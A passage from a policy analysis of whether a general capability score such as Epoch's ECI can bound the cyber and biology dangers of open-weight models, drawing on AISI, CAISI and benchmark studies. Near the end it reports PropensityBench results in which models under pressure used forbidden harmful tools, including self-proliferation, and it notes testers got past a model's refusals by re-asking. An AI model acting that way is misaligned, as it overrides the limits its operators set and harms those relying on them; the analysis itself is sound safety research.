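The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, so adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Halving them all while doubling every slope also changes nothing. The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of sentence comprehension, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. Epoch has since rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a model at 180 is not 20% more capable than GPT-5, just as 24°C is not 20% hotter than 20°C.

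It is harder to say whether equal steps are equal amounts. According to Epoch, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula gives this a precise meaning. It can be rearranged as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α*(*C* − *D*)

where *p* is the predicted score and *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds of a right answer. A given rise in capability multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, wherever the model starts. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, a rise of 0.23 doubles the odds. This takes one model from 50% to 67%, and another from 80% to 89%.

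Those two improvements count as equal because Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve. Somebody could stretch the upper half of the capability scale, reshape each benchmark's curve to compensate, and predict exactly the same scores. The data therefore support the order of the models much better than the distances between them.

Equal gains on the index can also correspond to unequal gains on another measure. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. If one model manages one-hour tasks, a model 5 points higher would manage two-hour tasks, and a model 20 points higher would manage 16-hour tasks. The first 5 points add one hour, while the last 5 add eight. The benchmark data don't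 show which scale more closely tracks the harm a model could do.

This affects the safety margin in premise 3, because the regulator sets the limit at *c* − *m*. If the danger level *c* is 180 and the margin *m* is the 22 points that OpenAI gained between GPT-4o and o3, the regulator has to assume that later training would add as many points to a much stronger model. The scale's units give no reason to expect the same gain at both levels.

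A legal limit would also need a fixed version of the index. Epoch fits all the data together, so new results can slightly shift the scores of old models, and Epoch may revise the two reference points. Scores already differ between versions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), which used the ECI to check how far behind the frontier researchers' tested models were, lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 142.0, while Anthropic's version of the index puts it at 140.5. That difference hardly matters for a chart of AI progress, but with a legal limit of 141 it would decide whether the model could be published.

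### Components and factors

The index works as well as it does because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Researchers have two standard ways to measure how strong this tendency is. Both start from a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.

Principal component analysis treats each model as a point in a space with one dimension per benchmark. If the scores rise and fall together, the points form a long, thin cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and the second is the longest direction at right angles to the first. Each component's share of variance is the fraction of the models' total spread that lies along it.

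Saying that one component explains 80% of the variance is mostly another way of saying that the benchmarks correlate strongly with one another. If 12 benchmarks have the same spread and every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component explains (1 + 11*r*)/12 of the variance. A correlation of 0.45, typical of human cognitive tests, gives 50%, and a correlation of 0.79 gives 81%.

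In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind the ECI. The first component explained about half the variance and its largest weights were all positive, so it resembles the index. The second had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of vision and very hard mathematics. Ho and colleagues summarise it as strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, which is how it got the name "Claudiness". Burnham found it only borderline significant, and he had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. But it matches what Anthropic was known to be working on at the time, which makes it less likely to be noise.

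Factor analysis splits each benchmark's variance into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part unique to that benchmark, which includes measurement error. It then models the shared part, called the common variance, with a small number of unobserved factors. A benchmark's loading on a factor shows how strongly the two are related. Researchers usually report a factor's share of the common variance, which is not comparable with a principal component's share of the total variance. A factor's share also depends on how many factors the researcher extracts. If there is only one, it accounts for 100% of the common variance by definition.

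The researcher needs a rule for how many components to extract. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance lies along each component. On standardised data the average eigenvalue is 1, so a component with an eigenvalue below 1 accounts for less variance than a single benchmark. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is stricter and keeps only components whose eigenvalues are larger than those found in random tables of the same size.

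### Twelve benchmarks in July 2026

The most informative test on recent models is Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*, which uses the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from July 6, 2026. Artificial Analysis tests all models in the same way, which avoids one source of noise in Epoch's data. Zhu kept 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting), and based the main results on the 96 configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks in advance and reported the failures.

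Benchmark scores vary mostly along one dimension. Every pair of benchmarks correlates positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first principal component explains 79.4% of the total variance. Its eigenvalue is 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data. The second component's eigenvalue is 0.91, below the 1.57 for random data, so parallel analysis keeps only one factor. The economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor. Zhu still extracted three factors to measure how dominant the largest was, and it accounted for 74.5% of the common variance.

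Part of that dominance could come from differences in release date. Two unrelated abilities would correlate across models from several years if developers improved both over time. Similarly, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children of all ages, because both increase with age, but only weakly among ten-year-olds. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor (R² = 0.505), and then removed the part of each benchmark score that release date could predict.

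After adjustment for release date, the leading factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points just missed Zhu's 15-point pass mark, and its 95% interval (−5.3 to 32.7) includes zero. When Zhu used one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. Release date probably explains some of the factor's dominance, but 96 configurations are too few to show how much. Release date is unlikely to explain all of it, because parallel analysis still kept one factor after the adjustment.

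A release rule would often compare models from different years. For example, a small open-weight model released in 2027 might have the same score as a large closed model from 2026. If the benchmarks correlate largely because developers improved everything at once, equal scores are weaker evidence that the two models have the same strengths.

Zhu also tested whether one number was enough to predict scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Zhu left out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. The average predicted well, with an R² of 0.771, and three factors predicted slightly better, with an R² of 0.808. The 95% interval for the improvement excludes zero. The gain was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks, and the factors also improved predictions for seven of the other eight benchmarks.

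These results come from linear methods, which add up weighted inputs. With tree-based methods, which predict through a series of yes-or-no splits, the average beat the three factors. The linear result deserves more weight because the trees fitted the economic benchmarks worse with both the average and the factors. But the difference is small and its direction depends on the method, so it is weak evidence for additional capabilities. Zhu's test was also fairly easy, since the other three economic benchmarks stayed in the data. Nobody has yet checked how well academic tests alone would predict all four.

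### From one factor to eight

Other researchers have counted more factors. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023). Burnell, Hao and colleagues found three, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023). Kearns kept five (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026). Maimon, Cohen and colleagues kept eight, with labels such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning" (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025).

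| Study | Data | Basis for the number of factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Structure expected from research on human intelligence | One general, one narrower |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Balance between fit and simplicity | Three, correlated |
| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard, 19 parts of one benchmark | Parallel analysis | Five, one dominant |
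| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | Eight |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One |

Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the same pattern. Burnell and colleagues found three factors that correlate with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a model that is strong in one tends to be strong in the others. Another researcher could explain those correlations by a general factor above the three, as psychologists do with human intelligence. Maimon and colleagues instead assumed that their factors were uncorrelated, so their analysis had to divide general ability among the factors and could not show it as something they share.

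The rules for choosing how many components to keep can also give different counts on the same data. Zhu's first two components hold 87% of the variance, so a threshold of 85% would have kept two where parallel analysis kept one. The second component, with nearly 8% of the variance, may be real even though it fails that test. Maimon and colleagues chose eight factors and checked that choice by refitting with other numbers. With six or seven factors, some skills merged, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. The eight factors also barely changed when they removed 30% of the models. Some of the eight are still weakly supported. No task has a loading above 0.38 on "social and ethical judgment", whereas many loadings on the broader factors exceed 0.8.

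The choice of tests matters at least as much. Factor analysis can find an ability only if several tests measure it and models differ in it. Maimon and colleagues included summarisation, grammar, legal questions and social bias, so they had more ways to find differences than Zhu did with 12 benchmarks. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting counts partly to the choice of tests, arguing that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that covered human intelligence and that AI researchers have no such collection. A skill that no benchmark measures, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, cannot show up as a factor, however much models differ in it.

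The choice of models also affects how strongly benchmark scores correlate. Correlations will be high in a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones, because size helps with nearly everything. Kearns found that the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after removing the effect of size. Burnell and colleagues had just 29 models, all from before mid-2023, and their three-factor model fitted poorly, as they acknowledge, so their study is weak evidence about current models. But they did find an early example of the mismatch between loss and index scores, since models trained to follow instructions were worse at predicting text and better at reasoning.

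The largest factor's share of the variance can also change when the scores are converted to a different scale. In Kearns's original analysis, the largest factor had 72% of the common variance. Kearns then converted the scores to log-odds, which spreads out differences near 0% and 100% and is the conversion that the ECI formula implies. The largest factor's share dropped to 41%, and the next factor had 37%. When Zhu converted scores in the same way, the largest factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. A regulator should therefore not treat any of these percentages as a fixed property of AI models.

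All five studies found that models' scores on different tests mostly rise together, and none found abilities that vary independently. This is good evidence for a useful general score. The number of further abilities depends on the tests, the models and the rule for counting abilities, and the existing data are not enough to determine it.

### When the choice of benchmarks changes the order

If one model beats another on every benchmark, it will have the higher average under any set of non-negative weights. If each model wins on some benchmarks, their order depends on the weights. Because the benchmarks correlate strongly, a model that is far ahead usually wins on nearly all of them, so its rank depends little on the weights. Models with similar averages often each win on some benchmarks, so their order depends on which benchmarks the index's designers included.

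*Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on combining benchmarks, cites work by Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt whose title includes the phrase "inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability". The example of A and B shows how such a trade-off arises. If every benchmark ranked models in the same order, their weights would not matter, but one benchmark would be enough. A broader set of benchmarks covers more abilities but produces more disagreements for the weights to resolve.

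In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. A general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark fit the data best. They then ranked the models again by the general factor alone, after allowing for differences in who had submitted each model and how it had been tuned. The new order was similar overall, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of models in the top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the original top 1% was still in the top 1%.

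Many entries on that leaderboard are slight variants of the same few models, so small changes can reorder them more easily than they could reorder different companies' flagship models. Still, a release limit is like the cutoff for that top 1%. Small differences don't affect the decision for models far above or below the limit, but they can lead to opposite decisions for models near it.

General scores based on people's preferences give different weights to skills again. In Chatbot Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Maimon and colleagues found that these votes mainly reflected broad comprehension and confident recall, and were only weakly related to precision and graduate-level reasoning. Two models with almost the same rating, 1322 and 1316, had very different skills. A regulator who cares about expert knowledge would have little reason to use such a rating.

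Developers can also train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, which would make their models' lag behind closed ones look shorter than it is. Under a fixed limit, inflated scores would make release decisions more cautious, since they could keep a weaker model from being published. The limit would also give developers a reason to stop inflating their scores.

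### What a dominant factor implies

Given the evidence for a dominant factor, a general-purpose model with a low ECI score will probably do badly on a new benchmark that resembles the existing ones. This makes the index useful for deciding which models to examine first. It suits that purpose better than training compute or loss because it reflects the finished model.

The single-scale rule would have to allow for errors in these predictions. When Zhu predicted economic benchmarks from the average of the others, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations (one standard deviation is the usual spread among models). If the errors follow a bell curve, about one model in 40 will beat its prediction by more than 0.9 standard deviations. Premise 2 requires a ceiling that no model below the limit exceeds, and predictions that are good on average don't guarantee one.

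A dominant factor also doesn't show that models have a single ability. Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer can't make a model better at one task without making it better at the rest. In the "contingent" world, separate abilities improve together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay to improve each one. Burnham takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the money that companies spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence.

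The correlation holds in both worlds, so a buyer choosing between commercial models can ignore which one we are in. The difference matters to a regulator because people who obtain a published model may want to improve just one ability. In the deep world, they could not make the model much better at cyberattacks without raising its general score. In the contingent world, they could train it for that skill alone, and its general score might hardly change. Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern with a harmless skill. Models tuned to follow instructions scored much higher than comparable models on the factor specific to the instruction-following benchmark, but slightly lower on the general factor.

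Finally, a share of variance describes a whole group of models, so a single exception barely changes it. Imagine 100 models and two tests, one of general knowledge and one of a dangerous skill, with scores measured in standard deviations from the average. Ninety-nine of the models get the same score on both tests. The other gets −2 for general knowledge and +2 for the dangerous skill, so its average is 0. The first principal component still holds about 96% of the variance. A rule that allows the release of every model with an average below 1 would allow the release of this one.

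## Whether dangerous abilities follow the general score

According to premise 2, a model's general score limits how dangerous it can be in any area. Researchers can check this by comparing general scores with results on tests of dangerous skills. The two mostly rise together, but models with similar general scores can differ widely in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, the area of danger with the most data.

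### Dangerous knowledge and dangerous skill

The best evidence for the premise comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks presented as tests of safety measured anything besides general capability. They studied 24 base models, which had only been through pretraining, and 22 chat models. They used the first principal component of ordinary benchmark results as each model's general score, and it explained just over 70% of the variance in both groups. They then calculated the correlation between that score and results on each safety benchmark.

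One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. Among base models, the general score had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the biology questions, 0.88 with chemistry and 0.86 with cyber. The figures for chat models were 0.87, 0.86 and 0.87. (The paper prints them with a minus sign because it counts dangerous knowledge as a safety failure.) Ranking these models by general score would therefore have come close to ranking them by dangerous knowledge.

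It is not very surprising that WMDP follows the general score closely, since it resembles the academic exams that went into that score. A test of practical skill at exploiting software flaws followed the score less closely, with a correlation of only 0.31 among base models and 0.49 among chat models. Models of that period could do little of this work, so chance may account for much of the variation in their results.

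Progress has been broad since then. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes models moving from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025. Success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% to over 40% in roughly the same period. Two abilities can rise together just because newer models are better at both, so comparing models released around the same time is more useful.

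The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published such a comparison in July 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets that open-weight model beside closed American models that came out within about three months of it. CAISI tested the American models with their external filters switched off, to measure what they could do and not what their makers allow. These are some of the scores, in percent:

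| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

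GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.8 on graduate science questions but gets little more than half its score on ExploitBench. The science scores are close partly because all four models answer nearly every question correctly. That doesn't explain the results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. They are only two points apart on PortBench, which is within the margin of error, and both have room to improve there, yet Mythos Preview is 16 points ahead on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead on the hacking puzzles, but that difference could be chance. Even within cyber, the size of the gap between two models depends heavily on the task.

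### Epoch's cyber index

The general ECI includes almost no cybersecurity tests, so Epoch AI built a separate Cyber ECI, described in *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks to the general ones and fits them all together with the same formula. It then holds each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed and re-estimates each model's capability from its cyber results alone. A Cyber ECI above the general score means the model does better on cyber tests than on the others.

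Epoch scales its domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general one. The Cyber ECI can therefore show a sudden jump, or one company's models pulling ahead, but not whether cyber ability is growing faster than general ability. A regulator who sets a fixed limit on the general score would need to know that, because if cyber ability grows faster, a model at a given score will be more dangerous than one with the same score a year earlier.

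Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used an early version of the index, with about fifteen benchmarks, to assess Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given the model to selected organisations in April to help them secure their software. Epoch estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the straight-line trend in cyber scores since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

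These figures relate each model's cyber ability to its release date, not to its general score. A model that was ahead of its time at everything would also be ahead in cyber, which would be consistent with premise 2. Mythos Preview's near tie with GPT-5.5 on PortBench suggests that it was not ahead at everything, but one programming benchmark is weak evidence about general ability.

Some observers had thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable at cyber tasks. According to Epoch AI, this was partly because several published results came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly because both models scored near the top of the older cyber benchmarks. The difference became clear only with harder tests, including ExploitBench. A regulator who relied on the older benchmarks would have thought the two models equally dangerous.

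Most of the benchmarks in the index measure exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. An attacker also has to find a flaw, and the evidence for a leap in that ability is weaker. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms. The startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

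If AISLE is right, models become useful for finding flaws at a much lower general score than they need to build advanced exploits. A regulator would then need to decide which of the two abilities the limit is meant to control.

### Short tasks and a long attack

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, more directly in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Each was a candidate for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it came out. AISI first gave them 70 short tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website or breaking a cipher. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner, and 8 an expert with ten or more years of experience. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million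 tokens per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which has about 20 computers in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

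GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older than GLM-5.2, got about as far. V4-Pro equals Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on this long one it did worse than GLM-5.2. It also fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at cyber.

AISI gives the long attack less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model may get stuck for different reasons. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may lose track of a long plan. The second explanation fits premise 2 better, since planning is a general ability that would improve with the general score. But it would also worry a regulator more, because someone could also write better software to help the model follow the plan.

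The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company. On the other hand, AISI did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards hardly interfered. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, usually in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by asking again.

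The open models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro on the network about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, an advantage that a capability score based on a fixed number of attempts leaves out.

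### Comparing the lags

If dangerous abilities follow the general score, open-weight models should be about as far behind in cyber as they are overall. Epoch AI calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been behind closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the general ECI. The table shows this gap alongside the results for particular models.

| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Closest closed model | Lag in months |
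|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | Best available, 2026 average | Varies | 4 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI | Long network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI | Long network attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |

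CAISI's measurements put GLM-5.2 two months closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. But that may reflect a very small difference in ability. The two closed models it resembles, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, score 153.7 and 155.3 on the general ECI, a gap much smaller than Epoch's uncertainty interval of about 10 points for each score. The premise that dangerous abilities follow the general score holds up well for this model, at least on short tasks.

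The general lag is uncertain because developers can train for public benchmarks. Z.AI placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private benchmark.

The same lag in months can also mean a larger gap in one ability than in another, because abilities improve at different speeds. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months behind can manage tasks a little over half as long as the frontier model can. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, at which the same model could manage tasks about 70% as long. In AISI's internal tests of 2025, open-weight models were six to ten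 months behind in cyber. The lag has since shortened, but each month of lag now means a larger difference in ability.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both of AISI's trends. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched only closed models from February 2026 or earlier, before that jump. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes Mythos and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol as a break in the cyber trend, and concludes that past lags are a poor guide to when open-weight models will catch up with those two models.

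### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The next strong open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, was weaker at cyber tasks than its reputation for programming suggests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. (CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% earlier the same month, so differences of a few points mean little.) The most serious result on that benchmark is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

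The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* connects this with an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, that Moonshot trained the model on the outputs of Anthropic's models. A model trained on another's answers picks up the skills those answers display, and the public versions of American models block much exploit work. If the accusation is true, this training would have raised Kimi K3's general score faster than its skill at cyberattacks.

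On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, while the most reliable closed models do so in six or seven out of ten. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the runs are independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. The average step therefore understates what a patient attacker could do with the model.

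In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found that Kimi K3 could solve some of CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on it. Irregular thinks Kimi K3 still trails closed models mostly because it is less reliable over long operations, and less because it lacks knowledge. As long as every model scores zero on a test, the results can't show which model will pass first or how the test correlates with general scores.

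GLM-5.3, which followed in August 2026, tied with Kimi K3 at 60 points on a general index and made its largest gains in cybersecurity and in coding tasks with many steps, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI delayed the weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By October, GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into working attacks. Kimi K3 never got full control on ExploitBench, which also gives the model a fix to start from.

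So two open-weight models had the same general score, and one seems to have been considerably more dangerous. The comparison is loose because the testers worked under different conditions and on different targets, Firefox and Chrome's engine. It is still the closest example in the 2026 record to the case premise 2 rules out, and it involves the type of model the release rule is for.

### Biology

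There is less evidence on biology than on cyberattack, but it gives more support to the premise that dangerous abilities follow the general score. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in each, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This agrees with the 2024 correlations, in which general scores predicted knowledge of biology at least as well as knowledge of cyberattack.

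The CAISI scores suggest that GLM-5.2 may have been closer to the frontier in biology than in cyber. On FrontierScience, which uses olympiad problems in biology, chemistry and physics, it was about 5 points behind Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a standard error of about 3 points on each score. On the cyber benchmark ExploitBench, it was 17 and 19 points behind them. Olympiad problems are a rough stand-in for weapons knowledge, but if models that do better on them also tend to know more about weapons, a limit on the general score chosen with cyberattacks in mind could be too high for biology.

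According to AISI, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and working out why an experiment failed. This makes it harder to find anyone who can grade further improvement on direct tests of biological skill. A high score for written advice also doesn't show how far a model can replace the materials, equipment and practice needed to make a weapon. In cyber, by contrast, the model can carry out the attack itself, and the tester can see whether it worked.

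SaferAI also reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive cyber or dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications). CAISI found the model more willing than American models to answer sensitive biology questions, but less willing than other Chinese models. CAISI graded those answers for compliance and detail but not for accuracy, so the result shows the model's willingness to answer but not its skill. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 refused most cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused to develop an exploit when the request stated no such purpose. Differences in wording may explain why SaferAI saw no refusals.

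### What a correlation of 0.9 leaves open

A made-up example shows how much models with the same general score can differ in a dangerous ability, even when the two are strongly correlated. Suppose that general scores and ability in one danger area both follow bell curves, measured in standard deviations from the average model. Their correlation is 0.9, about what Ren and colleagues found for dangerous knowledge. Suppose also that a model becomes dangerous when its ability in that area reaches 2 standard deviations above average.

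For a model with a general score of *g*, the expected dangerous ability is 0.9*g*. Individual models vary around that expectation with a standard deviation of

√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44

A model that scores 1.5 overall therefore has an expected dangerous ability of 1.35. This is 0.65 below the danger level, or about 1.5 of these smaller standard deviations, so the model has about a 7% chance of being over that level.

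A regulator usually cares about several areas. With four of them, and independent deviations in each, the chance that the model is over the level in at least one is

1 − 0.932⁴ ≈ 25%

Treating the areas as independent is the pessimistic assumption. If a model that beats expectations in one area tends to do so in the others, the figure is between 7% and 25%.

To hold the chance to 1% per area, the regulator must find the general score whose expected dangerous ability is 2.33 of the smaller standard deviations below 2:

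(2 − 2.33 × 0.44) / 0.9 ≈ 1.1

A limit of 1.1 withholds about 14% of all models, and more than 60% of those are below the danger level in all four areas. A model exactly at the limit still has a 4% chance of being above the danger level in at least one area. Lowering that chance to 1% requires a limit of about 0.9, which withholds nearly a fifth of all models. To keep the limit at 1.5 with a 1% risk per area, the correlation would have to be about 0.97, higher than any of the WMDP correlations.

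The correlation is also weaker among models of similar strength. In the same example, it is only about 0.5 among models with general scores between 1 and 2, which are the models a regulator needs the score to separate.

The example treats each model's deviation from the expected score as random, but developers choose what to train for. If a company works hard on cyber skill, its model can score much further above the expected value than a bell curve would suggest. A company can also deliberately keep a model weak in a dangerous area, and a limit on the general score then blocks the release of a model that would have been safe.

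### What models tend to do

A model's general score is an even weaker guide to how the model will behave. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models as agents in four areas: cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself and acquiring resources. Each agent had an approved tool and a forbidden one that would also finish the job, and its instructions explained the harm the forbidden tool would do. The approved tool always returned an error, and messages then put the agent under growing pressure, for example through a deadline or the threat of replacement. The researchers counted how often each model used the forbidden tool.

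On average, models used the forbidden tool in 19% of scenarios without pressure and 47% with it. When asked, they acknowledged more than 99% of the time that the tool was off limits. The correlation between safe behaviour and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena was about 0.10, but with only 12 models, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.6, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are less than a point apart on Epoch AI's general index, but under pressure o3 used the forbidden tool in 10.5% of scenarios and Gemini in 79%.

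In older results from Ren and colleagues, more capable base models complied with more harmful requests, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.54 across six types of request. Among chat models, most of those correlations were close to zero, which suggests that training after pretraining largely removes the link between capability and compliance. Stripping the refusal training out of open-weight models may restore that link, and the most capable models would then again be the most compliant with harmful requests.

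Most people who download a model don't retrain it to misbehave, so its original tendencies still matter for accidents. When Sehwag and colleagues tested open-weight models under pressure, Llama 3.1 70B used the forbidden tool in 55% of scenarios, while Qwen 2.5 32B, which has fewer than half as many parameters, used it in 23%. A small change in wording can undo such a difference. Qwen's figure rose to 49% when the researchers gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name but left the warnings in place.

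## Models made weak in chosen areas, and what later training can restore

Developers can try to make a model weak in one dangerous area before they publish its weights. Several Chinese companies did this in the autumn of 2026, mostly by leaving hacking material out of training. Where this works, two models with the same general score can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but a rule based only on the score treats them alike. People who download a model can also add abilities that its developer left out, so Premise 3 holds only if there is a known limit to what they can add.

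### Refusals, unlearning and filtering

After a model has acquired its knowledge, refusal training teaches it to decline certain requests. Unlearning also starts from a trained model, but it aims to erase the knowledge itself. In data filtering, the developer removes whatever text it finds on a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from that text. In reinforcement learning, the developer can leave out the dangerous tasks.

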